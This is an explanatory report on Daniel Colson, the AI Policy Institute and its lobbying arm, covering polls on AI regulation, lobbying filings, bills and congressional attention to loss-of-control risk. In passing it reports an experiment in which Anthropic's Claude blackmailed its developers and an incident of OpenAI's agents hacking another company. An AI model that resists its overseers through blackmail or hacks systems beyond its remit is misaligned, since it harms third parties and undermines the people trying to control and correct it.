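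Some independent polls have found even more lopsided results than AIPI's. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Unlike AIPI's central questions, that question includes a possible drawback. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% for federal authority to block a risky one. The Quinnipiac poll came after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, so part of its majority may reflect a change in opinion since June.

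These polls also support AIPI's finding that few people want a ban when a milder option is available. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow down, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. That 30% is somewhat more than the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails in AIPI's poll.

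The evidence for bipartisan agreement is weaker. AIPI's report calls partisan differences "negligible", but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told Annenberg in the summer that the government had done too little. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the same 22-point gap in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on a probability-based panel, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The widest partisan gap AIPI reported was half that size.

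One reason may be that "the government" meant a Republican administration, which Democrats were more willing to criticise. The parties are closer on what they want from AI policy. Labow found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

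Other pollsters also asked people to compare dangers and priorities in ways that AIPI did not. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Loss of control, AIPI's main concern, therefore worries the public, but less than deliberate misuse does. Competition with China also looks less important outside AIPI's question about America's enemies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll rated this competition highly important, about the same share as for promoting innovation.

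Results on who should be in charge depend heavily on the options offered. AIPI found that 62% preferred standards led by the federal government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. A Fox News poll in December 2025 offered more choices, and voters split among the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). In total, 61% chose some part of government, almost exactly AIPI's figure, but only 35% chose a federal one. On international cooperation, Fox News (2026) found voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI rules with other countries and acting independently, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. AIPI's question compared shared standards to nuclear and aviation agreements and let people say they were unsure, and Republicans favoured the standards by 49% to 33%.

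None of these independent results is about a specific bill, and they show little about how much voters care about AI compared with other issues. AIPI's own evidence on that is limited. In June 2026, 74% of its respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't show how they would vote. In July 2024, AIPI did ask Californians how they would react if their state representative supported SB 1047. The most common answer, at 47%, was that it would make no difference, while 38% would be more likely to vote for the representative and 16% more likely to vote against. AIPI left these results out of its press release.

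Neither party seems to have won over the voters who do care. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. The share answering "about the same" was largest for AI regulation, at 24%.

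## Colson's views on extinction risk and the laws he seeks

Colson directs two organisations that exist largely to prevent an AI catastrophe, but he has published little about how one would happen. His clearest statement is an article for TIME, in which he called AGI "an impending reality that carries enormous risk". He was responding to a September 2024 Senate hearing where former insiders, including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, warned that AI companies were moving fast towards AGI with very little oversight.

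Colson has used the word "impending," but he does not appear to have given a year for a catastrophe or a probability that one will occur.

### The dangers he describes

AIPI and AIPN both put loss of control first, and Colson presumably does too. His interviews also cover other concerns. In late 2023 or soon after, he discussed President Biden's executive order on AI on Sanjay Puri's podcast, *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson*. According to the show notes, he distinguished the risks of AI technologies from the risks of their applications, and worried that people would abuse open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He also talked about jobs and regulatory capture, where companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

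The podcast ended by discussing how AI's rapid evolution "challenges our role as the dominant thinkers". This hints that Colson thinks people could lose control if machines think better than they do. But he does not seem to have explained publicly how a particular system would escape its developers, or what would happen once AI could automate AI research.

His colleagues have said more, though Colson may not agree with all of it. Daniel Eth researches the intelligence explosion that automated AI research might cause. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford naming three connected problems: competition with China, mass unemployment, and the risk of any country losing control of a superintelligence it builds. Wildeford credited Mark Beall with calling the last problem a race of "humanity against time".

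### Why he thinks voters can move Congress

Colson's political argument is much more developed. When the AI Policy Institute launched in 2023, he said there was a broad consensus on AI "at a time when nearly every issue is polarized". Its launch poll found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That December, in POLITICO Tech's *What the public really thinks about AI*, he argued that fear of AI in both parties should spur regulators to act.

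By mid-2024 Colson was less hopeful that Congress would legislate quickly. He told TIME that because Congress was "so slow to act", there was a lot of interest in letting federal agencies make AI rules instead. The Supreme Court had just limited agencies' freedom to apply broad laws to new circumstances, which he said "definitely makes that harder".

This argument's weak point is that people can fear something without voting on it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Similarly, AIPI itself found that SB 1047 would leave many Californians' votes unchanged.

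That may be changing. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) reports that people at an ordinary meet-and-greet in suburban New Jersey in September 2026 asked their representative about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. Barrett attributes their mood to news reports, particularly of OpenAI's agents hacking another company in July. One meeting proves little, but it fits AIPI's 2023 prediction that politicians would have a stronger incentive to act once AI had larger effects on people's lives.

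### The objection about China

The most common argument against Colson's programme is that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, and that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century".

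Colson's answer, from 2024, is a "third way" between stopping AI and letting the industry do as it likes. He supported it with a poll showing that voters prefer a careful approach. The poll doesn't show that this approach would keep the US ahead, so Liccardo could accept its results and still think the voters were wrong.

Beall answers the objection more directly, arguing that winning the race does not make the winner safe if any country could lose control of a superintelligence. AIPN also lobbies on export controls for AI chips. If the controls worked, they could slow China down and give the US more time to be careful.

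Others doubt the danger itself. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, appeared alongside Beall at a House roundtable in April 2026. "I don't think it's going to kill us," he told lawmakers, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Dave Min's website. But he did want the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research", one of the things AIPN lobbies for.

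### Dinners, lobbyists and filings

AIPN starts with private conversation. In the year to mid-2025, it held about two dozen events with members of Congress, each lasting one to three hours. Starr told donors that these events allowed "relatively frank discussions about AGI risk". Beall also briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, the caucus's vice chair, retweeted Beall's post about the briefing, and Starr cited this as a sign of how well members had received the message.

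The outside firms, the Vogel Group and Skyline Capitol, help AIPN reach more offices. Skyline registered to lobby for AIPN in April 2025 and assigned three people, led by Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists the work under intelligence and describes the subject as awareness of transformative AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

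A year later, AIPN's own quarterly *Lobbying Report* (2026) named the same three people and three others. Four of the six had worked in Republican offices or served as a Republican member, and two had worked for Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and John Fetterman.

The filings do not give a clear total for spending. Legis1, a website that analyses lobbying disclosures, counted $349,000 up to September 2025, with $264,000 from AIPN's own filings and $85,000 from Skyline's. Congress.wiki lists $130,000 for AIPN, but this covers only Skyline's fees, apparently for the whole of 2025. Adding the $45,000 difference between the two Skyline figures brings the total to $394,000.

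Some of that money may be counted twice. Organisations with their own lobbyists are supposed to include what they pay outside firms, so AIPN's $264,000 may already contain Skyline's $85,000, which would make the total $309,000. Both totals leave out AIPN's own filings after September 2025. The two totals are between a quarter and a third of the $1.17 million that AIPN said it needed for that year.

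### The bills

In 2025, AIPN's filings were mainly about themes, such as testing, liability and stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. The report that Starr signed in April 2026 names 14 bills:

| Filed under | Bills and funding |
|---|---|
| Defence | AI Guardrails Act of 2026 (S. 4113); Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) |
| Trade | Chip Security Act; Remote Access Security Act; Stop Stealing Our Chips Act; Export Controls Enforcement Act; BIS STRENGTH Act; BIS IT Modernization Act; AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
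| Science | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938); AI Whistleblower Protection Act; VET AI Act; TEST AI Act; GUARDRAILS Act (S. 4216) |
| Budget | Research on AI alignment and control; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing body |

The report does not state AIPN's position on any of the 14, though AIPN's appeals to donors suggest it probably supports most of them. Six concern export controls or BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Another is about AI's effect on jobs, which is closer to the "current harms" that AIPN tells donors it focuses on less.

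The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which House members from both parties introduced in June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. The bill is meant more to keep AI away from China than to keep it under control. AIPN also classes the AI Guardrails Act as a defence issue, but does not appear to have published a position on it. The similarly named GUARDRAILS Act is a separate bill.

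The AI Risk Evaluation Act is closer to Colson's main concern. It would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, and the VET AI Act would create guidelines for outside audits. In late 2025 Legis1 described the Senate as "advancing" the Risk Evaluation Act. By September 2026 attention had moved to another bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. People close to the talks saw it as the only realistic chance to pass AI safety legislation before the November elections, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

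In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate then removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, another group that works with lawmakers, warned in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that preempting state laws might derail federal legislation the country needed. AIPN takes no position on preemption in its April report.

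States have kept passing AI laws. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, the year after he vetoed SB 1047. In 2026 he signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate by 2028 independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse notes that neither bill includes SB 1047's "kill switch" requirement. Lieu wants federal law to include such a requirement.

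The next Congress may be more willing to regulate, but any law would probably have to survive a veto by President Trump (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). It is also unclear which majority would pass it. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to constrain AI development, and one of pragmatists in both parties who want to speed up its adoption. AIPN's bills on audits would suit the first group better, while some of its bills on chips and security might appeal to the second.

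Senator Bernie Sanders announced a ban on superintelligence in September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) that goes well beyond Colson's "third way". ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake", but that objection does not apply to most of what AIPN lobbies on.

### How much credit AIPI deserves

AIPI tells donors on Manifund that at the start of 2025 hardly anyone in Congress was talking about AGI or about losing control of powerful AI. By mid-2026, it says, more than 30 members had publicly engaged with these topics without dismissing them. It claims "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift" and cites Beall's testimony to a House committee in June 2025 as a turning point.

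There is some good evidence for this. At that hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Jill Tokuda cited Beall's testimony that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats and asked him what would happen if a state lost control of its systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, also addressed Beall by name and said he suspected that what members had heard had "scared the hell out of many" of them. The quotations come from Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, which AIPI cites to support its claim.

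But that article does not credit Beall or AIPN with the change. Several members arrived with their own concerns. Raja Krishnamoorthi was already working on an AGI safety bill, and Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model had blackmailed its developers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, testified at the same hearing and could also have influenced the committee. Outside the hearing, Transformer cited recent articles by Senator Chris Murphy and the Democratic politician Pete Buttigieg as signs of the shift.

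AIPI's starting point is also a little too low. The Senate hearing that Colson wrote about for TIME took place less than four months before the start of 2025, and its witnesses talked about AGI at length. The figure of 30 members is hard to check because AIPI does not name them in its appeal. Thirty is about 6% of Congress, and a member could qualify by asking one serious question.

Other groups were doing similar work. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The Center for AI Policy drafted model legislation and hosted events before it ran out of money. All these groups have reason to claim success when raising funds, and several could have briefed the same member of Congress.

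The AI companies' own announcements also worried lawmakers. At the April 2026 roundtable, many members openly expressed concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted access to because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall reportedly warned that the US could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns, so on that occasion the lawmakers raised the existential question without much prompting from AIPN.

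The July attack by OpenAI's agents probably came too late to explain AIPI's count of 30 members, but it helps explain what Congress did next. Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation. Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack. OpenAI also began lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, a year after Starr warned donors that AIPN might lose out to corporate lobbyists.

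LaCasse reports that the main motive for the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. AIPN had spent more than a year giving Congress much the same warning. Its dinners and briefings may have made members more willing to believe Coxon, and Beall clearly reached some of them. But AIPI has not shown that it caused a sizable part of the shift. A profile of Colson on Manifund says his research "helped shape bipartisan legislation" on frontier AI but does not name a bill.
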